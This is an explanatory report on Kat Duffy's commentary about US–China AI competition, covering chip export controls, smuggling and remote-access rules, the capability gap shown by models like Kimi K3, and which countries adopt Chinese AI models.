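# Kat Duffy on US–China AI competition, export controls and tech diplomacy

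## Who is Kat Duffy, and what has she written about the AI contest between the United States and China?

Kat Duffy is senior fellow for digital and cyberspace policy at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American foreign affairs think tank and membership organisation. She also directs LEAD AI, a CFR initiative on how governments and companies use artificial intelligence. Since January 2025 she has occasionally commented on the contest between the United States and China over AI, mostly on the side effects of American limits on chip exports, what other countries want from AI, and who will write the rules for it. She has done so in a few short articles, some contributions to CFR collections and some interviews, and China is rarely the main subject.

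### From digital rights to AI

Duffy came to AI from human rights work. She began her international career in Colombia with the UN High Commissioner for Refugees. Later, at the US State Department and in non-profit organisations, she oversaw more than $100 million in foreign aid and philanthropy for democracy, rights and governance. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Kat Duffy* page, she concentrated on digital rights (such as free expression and privacy online), digital safety and the accountability of technology platforms. Some of her programmes paired high-risk civil society groups in emerging markets with private cybersecurity firms, and were among the first such partnerships. Her work on digital rights, digital security and open-source software reached more than 90 countries, according to the World Economic Forum's *Kat Duffy* page. She has a law degree and has lived in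 Colombia, Cuba, South Africa and Tunisia. She also served for five years on the board of the Global Network Initiative, which helps technology companies when governments press them to hand over user data or remove content.

Just before joining the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), Duffy directed the Task Force for a Trustworthy Future Web at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, and published its report, *Scaling Trust on the Web*. CFR's announcement, *CFR Welcomes Kat Duffy as a Senior Fellow*, does not mention AI or China, and lists her new duties as researching and writing about digital issues, writing posts for the Net Politics blog, and overseeing the Cyber Operations Tracker, CFR's database of state-backed cyber operations.

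LEAD AI brings together company executives, engineers, officials and civil society groups. It focuses on deployment, meaning the use of AI systems in governments, companies and public services rather than their development, and it treats deployment as a matter of foreign policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *LEAD AI* page lists the MacArthur Foundation, Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors and the Hewlett Foundation as funders. It lists no chipmaker or AI developer, which matters a little because many of the most vocal participants in the debate sell chips or models.

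Other people at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) cover chips and Chinese politics. *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2026, contains forecasts for the year by six fellows, including Duffy. Chris McGuire, senior fellow for China and emerging technologies, put the American lead at seven months and estimated how much computing power new chip sales would add in China. Adam Segal, who directs CFR's digital policy programme, wrote about how to track progress inside China, including the Chinese army's term for a force that runs on AI. Duffy wrote about laws coming into force and who is responsible for what an AI system does. A month earlier, when Washington decided to let a powerful American chip into China, the analysis CFR listed was by McGuire, Michael Horowitz and Zongyuan Zoe Liu.

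Duffy's career has given her first-hand knowledge of how foreign governments, companies and activists adopt technology, and of what makes them trust or distrust a supplier. She is an informed generalist on how many chips the Chinese company Huawei can make next year and on what China's leaders intend, so her claims about those questions need support from specialists who estimate chip production or study Chinese policy documents.

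### Chips, models and the turns in US policy

A modern AI model is a program with billions of numerical settings, called parameters or weights, which it learns by training on very large amounts of data. Training the model and running it for users both take enormous numbers of calculations. The computing power this requires is usually called compute.

Laptop processors (CPUs) are poorly suited to the job. Graphics processing units (GPUs), originally made for video games, can do a great many calculations at once. The American company Nvidia dominates the GPU market. In Marketplace's *Why doesn't Nvidia have more competition?* (2025), the equity analyst Sebastien Naji put its share of AI chips at about 85 to 90%, and attributed its lead to the speed of its chips and to the software and community of developers around them. Nvidia designs the chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures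 them, using machines from a handful of Dutch, Japanese and American suppliers.

That supply chain gives Washington its leverage. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote in a June 2025 column on its *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page that a leading AI system needs data, algorithms, advanced chips and power-hungry data centres, and that the United States has a monopoly only in the design of advanced chips. Washington can use that position through export controls, which are government rules that ban or license the sale of certain goods and technology abroad. American controls can also cover goods that foreign firms make with American technology, software or equipment. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) lists the stated aims as keeping the American lead in chips and AI and slowing China's development of rival capabilities,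 including military ones.

A few other terms recur in Duffy's remarks and the surrounding debate. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The best Chinese models trail the American frontier by several months or more, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and adapt, and Chinese developers specialise in releasing such models. Several American developers say they are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. The Global South is a diplomatic term for the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East.

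American policy on chips has changed direction several times while Duffy has been commenting on it:

- October 2022. The Commerce Department restricted sales to China of certain advanced chips and of equipment for making them. A year later it tightened the thresholds, because Nvidia had designed chips for the Chinese market that fell below them.

- January 2025. In its last days the Biden administration issued a worldwide framework for chip exports, the AI Diffusion Rule. It exempted 18 close partners from licensing and capped the total computing power that most other countries could buy. For China, Russia and a few others, officials were to presume that the answer to any application was no.

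- May 2025. The Trump administration withdrew the framework days before it was due to take effect, partly, on Froman's account, to clear the way for very large chip sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

- August 2025. Having required a licence for Nvidia's H20, a chip modified for China, the administration approved its sale there, with 15% of the proceeds going to the US government.

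- December 2025. President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, in exchange for a 25% fee. The rule that followed in January 2026, which the law firm Pillsbury explains in Pillsbury's *Trump Administration Takes Several Trade Actions Targeting Advanced AI Semiconductors* (2026), replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. It also limited shipments of a given chip to China to half the volume that goes to customers in the United States.

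- January 2026. The rule on H200 sales also addressed remote access, the use over the internet of chips that sit in a data centre somewhere else. Exporters must identify any remote users in China and several other countries, and explain how the buyer will keep unauthorised users out. The loophole was familiar by then. Froman had pointed in 2025 to Chinese firms that used shell companies to rent American chips from cloud providers in Southeast Asia.

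Through all this, the most advanced American chips stayed off limits to China. Feith, a Hudson Institute analyst, testified in June 2026 that the administration's policy was still that Nvidia's Blackwell generation should not go there. Export controls have also spread beyond hardware. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* is about a 2026 episode in which the government used them to keep an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from foreign nationals.

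### Her record in date order

- 31 January 2025, comment. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a free chatbot that rivalled ChatGPT, apparently at a fraction of the cost. For Froman (2025), in *DeepSeek*, Duffy contributed about 120 words, including a warning that pressure on Chinese developers could make China the leader in cheap, efficient AI.

- May 2025, event. She presided over a CFR discussion of AI and national security.

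- 28 May 2025, interview. She told Marketplace that decent, inexpensive Chinese chips would find an enormous market abroad.

- 30 May 2025, signed article. Duffy and Elbaum (2025), in *Trump's 'Big, Beautiful' Blunder on AI*, objected to a budget bill that protected federal AI research but cut the wider science it draws on, at a moment when China and the United States appeared "nearly tied".

- 24 July 2025, comment. Seven CFR experts assessed the administration's new AI strategy, Brandt, Duffy and colleagues, in *The Opportunities and Risks of Trump's AI Action Plan*. Duffy welcomed its support for American AI exports against subsidised Chinese products and criticised its treatment of allies as markets to capture.

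- 12 January 2026, comment. Her essay in the collection by McGuire and colleagues, "Two Tracks, No Map", is mainly about governance, with China as one of several models.

- 28 February 2026, interview. She discussed the Pentagon's quarrel with the AI developer Anthropic over military uses of its models on a podcast, Hendrix (2026), in *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*.

- 19 March 2026, signed article. Duffy, in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, argued that the government's retaliation against the company was costing the country credibility while Chinese rivals surged.

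- 23 July 2026, signed article. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, took up a proposal from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an American-led body to set standards for frontier AI.

CFR's archive pages list many entries by author name alone, but most can be identified from their order and co-authors. For example, the entry with Vinh Nguyen and Elham Tabassi matches the July 2026 title on the Council on Foreign Relations' *Digital Policy* page. The day given for the Anthropic article comes from an aggregator's entry, ThinkTankWeekly's *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* (2026). LEAD AI's archive has another solo piece by Duffy, listed without a title or date, between the collections of July 2025 and January 2026, so the list above is probably one article short.

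### Which of these are her views?

The three signed articles are the most reliable evidence of Duffy's views. Two have co-authors, and although she endorses the whole text of both, outsiders can't tell which sentences originated with her.

In collections, Duffy is the sole author of her own comments, but the text after them is by others. The closing paragraph of the DeepSeek collection, which calls for "weaponizing openness responsibly," reads as if a think-tank fellow wrote it, but Froman then reveals that it was written by DeepSeek's chatbot.

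Interviews with Duffy don't always make clear which words are hers. The Marketplace piece compares top-of-the-line chips to Ferraris and the coming Chinese ones to Toyota Camrys, but that comparison is outside the quotation marks and may be the reporter's. The estimate that Huawei is a few years behind Nvidia is also unquoted, though the reporter attributes it directly to her.

Her remarks as a panel guest would also count as her own views. LEAD AI's archive lists two events that feature her alongside other speakers, again without titles, and nothing in those entries connects them with China.

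Duffy also presided over events, and the one in May 2025 is the most likely source of misquotation because her guests made nearly all of its many remarks about China. The transcript is on the Council on Foreign Relations' *Transition 2025 Series* page. The guests were Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; Will Hurd, a former congressman and CIA officer; and Segal. Hurd said that China was teaching AI to six-year-olds and wanted an AI-literate population by 2030. Clark said that American AI companies would need about fifty gigawatts of new power by 2027, and that China was starting several nuclear reactors a year while the United States failed to keep up. Segal said that since DeepSeek the competition had come to depend on diffusion, the spread of a technology among its users, and that Chinese firms were already adapting cheaper models to the needs of emerging economies.

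Segal made this point in reply to a question from an audience member who worked at Meta. It is close to what Duffy had written in January, but she did not comment on it, so it is not a second statement of her position.

Her questions are weak evidence of her own views for a more general reason, which is that a moderator picks premises to draw out the guests. Duffy asked the panel for the most immediate dangers of AI, then told them to "flip the coin" and name the greatest opportunities. When she asked Segal about American partnerships abroad, she raised the question of which country others would turn to for their AI, but as something he had thought about. Her response to Hurd's call for longer budget cycles, "It's a great point", was a courtesy. Some of her questions do contain assertions, such as the remark that attention was moving from building large models to deploying them. That fits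 what she says elsewhere, and her signed work is the better source for it.

She stepped out of her role once, claiming "moderator's privilege" to say that AI helps spread disinformation but also makes content moderation much faster and more precise.

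## Does Duffy think chip export controls help or hurt the United States?

Duffy has warned that American chip controls may push Chinese developers into becoming the world's leading makers of cheap AI. In the articles and interviews listed above, she does not say whether the benefits of the controls outweigh this risk. She gave the warning in January 2025 and has not argued it at length since. Her January 2026 essay does not discuss chips, although three other fellows in the same collection wrote about selling H200 chips to China. In *Your Students Asked About AI. A CFR Expert Answered*, from October 2026, a student asked how to think about beating China. Duffy did not mention chips in her reply. She said that nobody agrees where the finish line is and that each country will lead in some areas, but she was troubled that "we're losing to ourselves".

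### The warning of January 2025

DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained a GPT-4-level model for just $5.6 million, according to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). In January it released its free chatbot and offered a more advanced model, R1, at very low prices. Its developers said they had relied largely on chips less sophisticated than those Washington restricts, though sceptics suspected the company had used more computing power and money than it admitted. American technology shares fell on 27 January, and some commentators concluded that the export controls were useless or even harmful.

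Duffy's comment appeared four days later in the collection by Froman. Laid out in steps, her argument runs as follows:

1. American policy keeps the best chips from Chinese developers.
2. Developers who are short of chips have to get more out of each one.
3. Their models therefore cost less to train and run, and use less electricity.
4. Many governments and entrepreneurs abroad, who want useful AI soon and have little interest in AGI, prefer those models.

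Duffy says the pressure risks making China "the global leader in developing cost-effective, energy-saving approaches to AI". She leaves the second step unstated and never uses the phrase "export controls" in her comment, though the "highly constrained environment" she describes almost certainly refers to them. She warns of this risk but does not call for repealing or loosening the controls. A reader could accept all four steps and still support the controls, if slowing China's military AI mattered more to them than the market for cheap models. Half of her complaint is about American developers, whose "compute or bust" mindset she thinks most countries don't share, and the obvious remedy for that is cheaper American models.

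In the same collection, Sebastian Elbaum, CFR's technologist-in-residence, thought that limited resources had probably driven some of DeepSeek's gains, and he pointed to two techniques. DeepSeek's engineers programmed their chips at a very low level to get around limits on bandwidth, the rate at which data moves through the hardware. They also used reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, without human intervention. Scarcity explains the low-level programming better than it explains the reinforcement learning. The latest Nvidia hardware would have made the programming easier, but even a laboratory with plenty of chips would want a model that improves without human help. The controls are therefore responsible only for efficiency gains that Chinese engineers would not have pursued without them.

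Horowitz expected Chinese companies to innovate around export controls but still considered the controls useful because, in his view, they "generally just buy you time" to extend a lead through investment. By that standard, the controls can still succeed even if they make Chinese companies more efficient, if the United States uses the time well.

Rush Doshi, who directs CFR's China Strategy Initiative, doubted that chips had been as scarce as the story implied. He thought DeepSeek had almost certainly benefited from enforcement loopholes that Washington could in theory close. He therefore considered it too early to discuss weakening the controls, and thought there might eventually be reason to strengthen them. Three weeks later, the University of Virginia's *DeepSeek’s Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) took a similar view. It said that DeepSeek had used its hardware efficiently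 but still needed highly sophisticated chips, which it had obtained through gaps and delays in the rules.

That week, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) came closest to Duffy's argument but went further, suggesting that the controls might be accelerating China's AI progress in general. Duffy's claim covered only cost and energy, which makes it easier to defend.

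### An illustrative example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that side A has 10 units of compute and side B has 1, and that what each can achieve depends on its compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. Because B is short of chips, it develops a method that triples its efficiency. B publishes the method, and A then adopts it.

| Stage | A | B | Ratio | Cost of a fixed task in a third country |
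|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 × 1 = 10 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 10 to 1 | 100 |
| B triples its efficiency | 10 × 1 = 10 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 3.3 to 1 | 33, with B's model |
| A adopts the method | 10 × 3 = 30 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 10 to 1 | 33, with either model |

B is now as far behind at the frontier as it was at the start. The third country pays a third of the old price, and if it first saw that price on B's model, it may credit B and become its customer. The part of Duffy's claim that still holds is that scarcity can make China the supplier other countries associate with affordable AI, even while the United States keeps its full lead in capability.

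Suppose that B would have had 5 units of compute without the controls. Scarcity would have to make B five times as efficient as it would otherwise have been to make up for the lost compute. Once A copies the method, B is worse off at the frontier, however large the efficiency gain. This assumes that A copies promptly. If American developers are as attached to scale as Duffy says, they may be slow to copy, and B's gain at the frontier would last longer.

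### How scarce are chips in China?

The gap in production is much wider than 10 to 1. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, cited estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the United States would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026 and Huawei between 62,000 and 160,000, or one or two per cent of American output. Feith also testified that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Feith advocates tighter controls, but leaders at the Chinese companies Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have themselves publicly called limited access to advanced chips a major constraint.

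Chinese firms use imported, smuggled and rented chips as well as those made in China. Counting all of these, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimated that the American advantage in compute would be about six or seven times in 2027 if enforcement did not tighten.

These figures also bear on what Duffy told Marketplace in May 2025, when a reporter asked why Nvidia had so little competition. She expected China to be Nvidia's biggest competitor in the near future. Once Chinese companies could make decent, inexpensive chips, she said, there would be "an enormous thirst in the global market" for them. She cited the precedent of Huawei's phones, which she said were poor at first but later became serious rivals to iPhones and Android devices.

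The demand may well exist, but by mid-2026 Huawei could not make enough chips for China, let alone for export. The phone comparison is also weak on one point, because Huawei improved its phones when it could have its best processors made abroad. Controls on factories and chipmaking machines now block much of that route. Duffy's prediction depended on Chinese firms learning to produce such chips, so the shortage delays the outcome she predicted but does not prove her wrong.

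### Kimi K3 and the gap in capability

The best Chinese models are months behind the frontier, but they would be years behind if chips were all that mattered. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind. CAISI (2026) later judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025.

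Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, is the hardest case for anyone who thinks the controls are working. Moonshot said it was comparable to the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports tests by the British and American governments, found that its hacking skills were significantly below theirs. One test used 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but it never achieved the most serious result, running its own code on the target. The top models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the top American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The results are preliminary and cover only cyber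 skills.

In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman and McGuire, 2026), McGuire took this to mean that China was about six months behind in cyber, and he estimated that it was six to eight months behind overall. His January estimate was seven months, so by his estimates the gap had hardly changed.

Others think the gap has nearly closed. K3 ranked behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the general index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* The same article quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, whose report on K3 is titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence measured a performance gap of 6% in June, down from an average of 10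 to 15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, put it at around 3%. But by late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) described a possible lag of up to nine months.

Some of this disagreement comes from using different measures. A gap of a few per cent on a general ranking can represent half a year of progress, because most strong models do well on most of the questions. Long, difficult tasks, such as taking over a network, show larger differences between models. The lag in months is the better guide for a military commander worried about cyberattacks. But a gap of 3 or 6% makes almost no difference to a ministry that wants to summarise documents or answer citizens' questions, which is the sort of customer Duffy had in mind.

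K3 is also awkward for Duffy's argument because it is not cheap. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens (the word fragments in which developers measure use), which McGuire noted is more than some versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagship models. With 2.8 trillion parameters, K3 is too large for an ordinary computer and needs a data centre with advanced chips, almost all of which are American. Bloomberg's analysts still described the Chinese approach as leaner than the American one, and DeepSeek's prices were low. But a shortage of chips does not reliably lead companies to build smaller, cheaper models, and a Chinese company that gets enough compute may build large ones, as American companies do.

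### Smuggled and rented chips

The White House said Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. It also accused the company of distillation, which means querying American models many times and training its own on the answers. If so, Moonshot avoided part of the constraint that Duffy described.

Feith cited an estimate that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips into China equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all China's compute. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send restricted chips to China through Malaysia.

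The biggest scandal concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company. According to McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, a newly registered Singapore owner took over Megaspeed three weeks after Washington blocked sales to Chinese-headquartered firms worldwide. Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider four days later, in November 2023. Megaspeed had no customers then and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, but it went on to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips, with the Chinese company Alibaba as its anchor customer. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

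In November 2026 reports described a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence agencies suspected of working for China. On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he had probably learned around 2025 that some chips might be reaching China, and that he had not known Megaspeed was diverting any. Senators repeatedly asked how many chips Megaspeed had received but did not get the number, which McGuire considers the most important fact still missing.

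Renting chips in data centres abroad is simpler than smuggling them, and until recently it was often legal. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted this on 19 November in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will supply a significant volume of compute to firms with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Data centres that already did so have 90 days to obtain one. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the customer is American. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media, and it narrows the ways Chinese designers can have chips made in foreign factories.

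According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, the government's measure of chip power. An H100 scores roughly 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting work between linked sites.

All this supports Doshi's reading more than Duffy's. Chinese engineers did become more efficient under pressure, but they also had large amounts of hardware that the controls should have denied them, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much each contributed. The new rule may make that easier to judge. If Chinese developers lose access to rented chips and their models get cheaper but fall more months behind American models, both Duffy and the supporters of controls will have been right.

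### The H200 sales

Meanwhile, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it possible in January to sell China a better chip, the H200, subject to the volume cap and the checks on remote users. Another condition in the Federal Register is that the sales must not divert factory capacity from chips of similar or better quality for American customers.

In his January collection with colleagues, McGuire estimated that the sales could advance China's domestic computing power by two to three years in 2026 alone. Horowitz thought the chips were more likely to help Chinese firms compete at the frontier than to weaken China's incentive to invest in its own suppliers.

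Neither had much chance to happen in the first months. Feith testified that China had received no H200s as of April, perhaps because Beijing wanted its laboratories to depend on Huawei, or because some laboratories hoped for better chips or already had them. Selling H200s would relieve the pressure on Chinese developers and slow their search for efficiency if Duffy's mechanism were the only factor, but Beijing seems willing to keep up that pressure itself.

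### The argument over tighter controls

McGuire favors tight controls because he thinks compute is the one ingredient China can't copy. Distillation reproduces part of the training process at almost no cost, and Washington probably can't stop it completely. But the rest of the training takes enormous computing power, as does running the finished model for customers around the world. He thinks K3 showed that China is becoming more dependent on American technology. He also thinks AI increasingly speeds up its own development, which would make a lead of a few months worth more each year. He expects Congress to pass further limits by the end of 2026, including a ban of at least 18 months on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China.

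Feith answers the objection that controls only push China to make its own chips. He points out that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls, and that its drive for self-reliance began before the chip rules. He argues that selling China more chips would support that drive.

Castro (2026) argues against sweeping chip export controls in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal*, a paper from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. Castro accepts that the United States should keep advanced chips from the Chinese military, but prefers enforcement against particular offenders. Castro argues that sweeping restrictions cost American chipmakers revenue, burden legitimate cloud companies, and give the Chinese market to the domestic suppliers Beijing wants to build up. Beijing reportedly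 told state-funded data centres in November 2025 to use Chinese chips, and discouraged purchases of the H200 two months later.

That evidence shows that American controls can serve Beijing's industrial policy, but it also suggests that looser controls wouldn't keep China dependent on Nvidia for long, since Beijing is prepared to refuse the chips.

Rhodium Group's projections help to size the disagreement. They give the ratio of American compute to all the compute available to Chinese firms, under two policies and two outcomes for China's own chip industry:

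| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking does poorly | 2030, if it does well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser: rented compute through US cloud companies | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Tighter: no H200s, strict limits on smuggling and renting | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

If the critics are entirely right, tight controls would make China's chip industry succeed and loose ones would make it fail. The United States would still have five times China's compute in 2030 either way, and tight controls would give it a bigger lead until then. On compute alone, tighter controls are therefore at least as good for the United States. The critics' better arguments are about lost revenue and Chinese retaliation, which the compute ratios don't measure. The ratios also don't measure the harm that Duffy named, since a country can have five times its rival's compute and still lose customers to the rival's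 cheaper models.

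## What does Duffy think would win over allies and the Global South?

Duffy thinks most countries will favour whoever gives them useful AI soon, a claim she made in her January 2025 comment on DeepSeek. She also thinks the United States can offer a tradition of openness, due process and accountability that China can't easily match. This second claim comes from scattered remarks since then, mostly about American domestic policy. Evidence up to December 2026 supports the first claim well but the second only in part. Distrust keeps Chinese products out of some governments, but many companies and individuals, including American ones, use Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable or readily available.

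### Useful AI before AGI

In the comment she gave Froman, Duffy wrote that the American focus on AGI and ever larger models did not match what most countries need. She thought they were most interested in using "functional AI" as quickly as possible, and that existing chips and open models could do much to make that possible. She doesn't define functional AI, but the contrast with AGI suggests she means software that can already do a particular job well enough, such as a dictation tool for a clinic or a phone line that answers farmers' questions in their own language.

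Duffy focuses on whose AI other countries will use, while much of the debate in Washington is about whether the US or China can produce the best model or the most chips. Other countries' choices matter because a government that runs its hospitals or tax office on one supplier's systems trains its staff on them and connects its data to them. Switching then becomes expensive, and the supplier gains a say over prices, updates and technical standards.

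The two contests are less separate than Duffy's contrast implies, because cheap models often draw on expensive ones. House Homeland Security Committee (2026), a November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two House committees, makes this point and cites federal investigations into how major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to distill American frontier models. If so, American spending on ever larger models has helped produce the inexpensive ones that Duffy says other countries want, and Chinese companies are winning many of the users.

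In July 2025, Duffy commented on the administration's AI Action Plan in Brandt and colleagues. She supported federal incentives for "full stack" exports, which bundle hardware and software into one offer, but thought the plan's zero-sum tone would be "discordant abroad". India and the European Union were trying to depend less on anyone's technology, including America's, so they were unlikely to rush into an American-led alliance. The State Department had also just dismissed many of the people with the technical knowledge to build one. The National Taxpayers Union, an American advocacy group, took up her criticism in *The New US AI Action Plan's Missed Opportunity* and called diplomacy the plan's weakest part.

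### Accountability as a selling point

LEAD AI, an initiative that treats deployment as foreign policy, is studying what trustworthy use of AI looks like in practice and how it could set American AI apart from other countries' products. Its page on the Council on Foreign Relations site presents this as an open question and offers no evidence that foreign buyers will pay for trustworthiness.

Duffy's colleague Vinh Nguyen is more confident. In *Assuring Intelligence*, Nguyen describes trust as infrastructure that the United States has already built for aviation, finance and pharmaceuticals, and could build for AI. An airline can rely on a regulator's certificate instead of testing every part of a new aircraft itself. A credible certificate for a frontier model could be very valuable to a small country's health ministry, which can't test the model itself. The American-led standards body that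 Duffy, Nguyen and Elham Tabassi discussed in July 2026 might issue such certificates, but foreign buyers would have to believe it was independent of the White House.

Duffy said the United States would lead best by relying on its openness, due process, accountability, support for innovation and recruitment of talent, which is her fullest list of American strengths. She was speaking at a panel in Washington on 11 September 2026, where the moderator, Justin Hendrix, had asked what Congress should do to get AI governance right, leaving China aside. Hendrix (2026) published the transcript as *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*.

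She then gave two examples of the country failing to do so. The first, she said, was that Americans don't know who finances AI because venture capital and private equity are so opaque, and many of the innovators don't know who is funding them either. The second was a data centre in Memphis that she said was producing terrible results for people living nearby. She said rules that would have made it safer already existed, but officials had cut the permitting process short in the rush to support AI.

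Since Hendrix had set China aside, this advice was about governing AI at home, not winning foreign customers. Duffy made the international connection three weeks later, when she told students that America must lead because AI systems around the world should reflect due process, accountability and fairness. Without those values, she said, AI would make it easier for governments to control citizens.

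That is a good reason for Americans to want foreign customers, and for people in other countries to hope their governments buy American. It is a weaker reason for the governments themselves, some of which want more control over their citizens. Buying American software also doesn't guarantee due process. If a welfare office uses an American model to reject claims and allows no appeal, its claimants have no more due process than they would with a Chinese model. LEAD AI also claims that deployment decisions are governance decisions. That claim fits this problem better because it puts the responsibility on whoever uses the system.

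### The argument over science funding

Duffy's case also depends on the United States continuing to have something worth exporting. In May 2025 Duffy and Elbaum argued that cutting the wider science that the National Science Foundation (NSF) supports would damage AI, even if AI research itself were protected. They said AI relies on work not labeled AI, such as data management, cybersecurity, networking and programming languages, and needs chemists, biologists and engineers to give it worthwhile problems. They compared the policy to buying a world-class supercomputer and giving it nothing meaningful to do.

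Their main figures concern the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal programme that gives academics access to computing power. They wrote that one supercomputing centre supported by NAIRR serves thousands of researchers at 200 universities for $10 million a year. They compared this with the estimated $170 million that Meta spent training a single model and the $191 million that Google spent on Gemini Ultra. Google's spending on that one model would fund the centre for about 19 years. Academic access is cheap by comparison, but the figures are weak evidence of which spending does more for American AI, since the two pay for different things.

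Their historical argument is better. University researchers spent decades developing deep neural networks, the technique behind today's models, while many others dismissed it. A company chasing near-term returns would probably have given up on it.

Congress largely rejected the cuts. The White House had asked for $3.9 billion for the NSF in 2026, less than half the previous year's budget, but in January 2026 Congress approved about $8.75 billion, a cut of roughly 3%. The administration also moved closer to Duffy and Elbaum's position on NAIRR by promising in its Action Plan to expand it, which Duffy welcomed. So their prediction of damage has not been fully tested, and any loss of basic research would take years to affect the products that other countries buy.

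### Who uses Chinese models?

Developers usually get open-weight models from Hugging Face, a website for sharing them. Chinese developers had 17.1% of all downloads there between August 2024 and August 2025, against 15.8% for American developers, according to a Stanford analysis covered in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. In September 2025 Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models. Among popular new models the Chinese lead was much larger, at 44.2% to 27.9%, according to The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen by March 2026. It also found that Chinese laboratories charge far less than their competitors for high-end products.

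Download counts are a rough guide to use, because a developer may download a model ten times and abandon it, while a company may serve millions of customers from a single download. They also leave out closed models, which most leading American developers sell by subscription or through a paid API. Brookings found that American companies earn far more from their models as a result. China is therefore ahead among developers who want a free model to adapt, while the United States is ahead among paying customers.

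Which chatbot people use depends heavily on access. ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) gives Microsoft's estimates of DeepSeek's market share as 89% in China, 56% in Belarus and 49% in Cuba, with low use in North America and Europe. Republic World (2026) adds about 43% in Russia, 25% in Iran, and 11 to 14% in several African countries, including Ethiopia, Uganda, Zimbabwe and Niger. DeepSeek did best where American services face restrictions, and in many places its popularity coincided with the use of phones from Huawei and other Chinese makers that had it as the default chatbot.

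People in Cuba or Belarus had little chance to compare the two countries' values, so the African figures are a fairer test of Duffy's claim. They show a real but modest foothold for a company that few people outside the industry had heard of a year earlier. The data come from Microsoft, which sells competing products. Microsoft started with data on its own users and adjusted for differences in devices and internet access, as *Global AI adoption in 2025* explains. Those adjustments matter most in poor countries, where fewer people use Microsoft's software.

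### Cheapness without trust

The strongest evidence against trust as a selling point comes from the United States. The House Homeland Security Committee report found that American businesses, from start-ups to Fortune 500 companies, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because of their cost, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and that no American open-weight model was competitive at the price and performance customers wanted. The chairs want Washington to act against Chinese AI and examined only three companies closely, but the details come from the companies' own documents and briefings.

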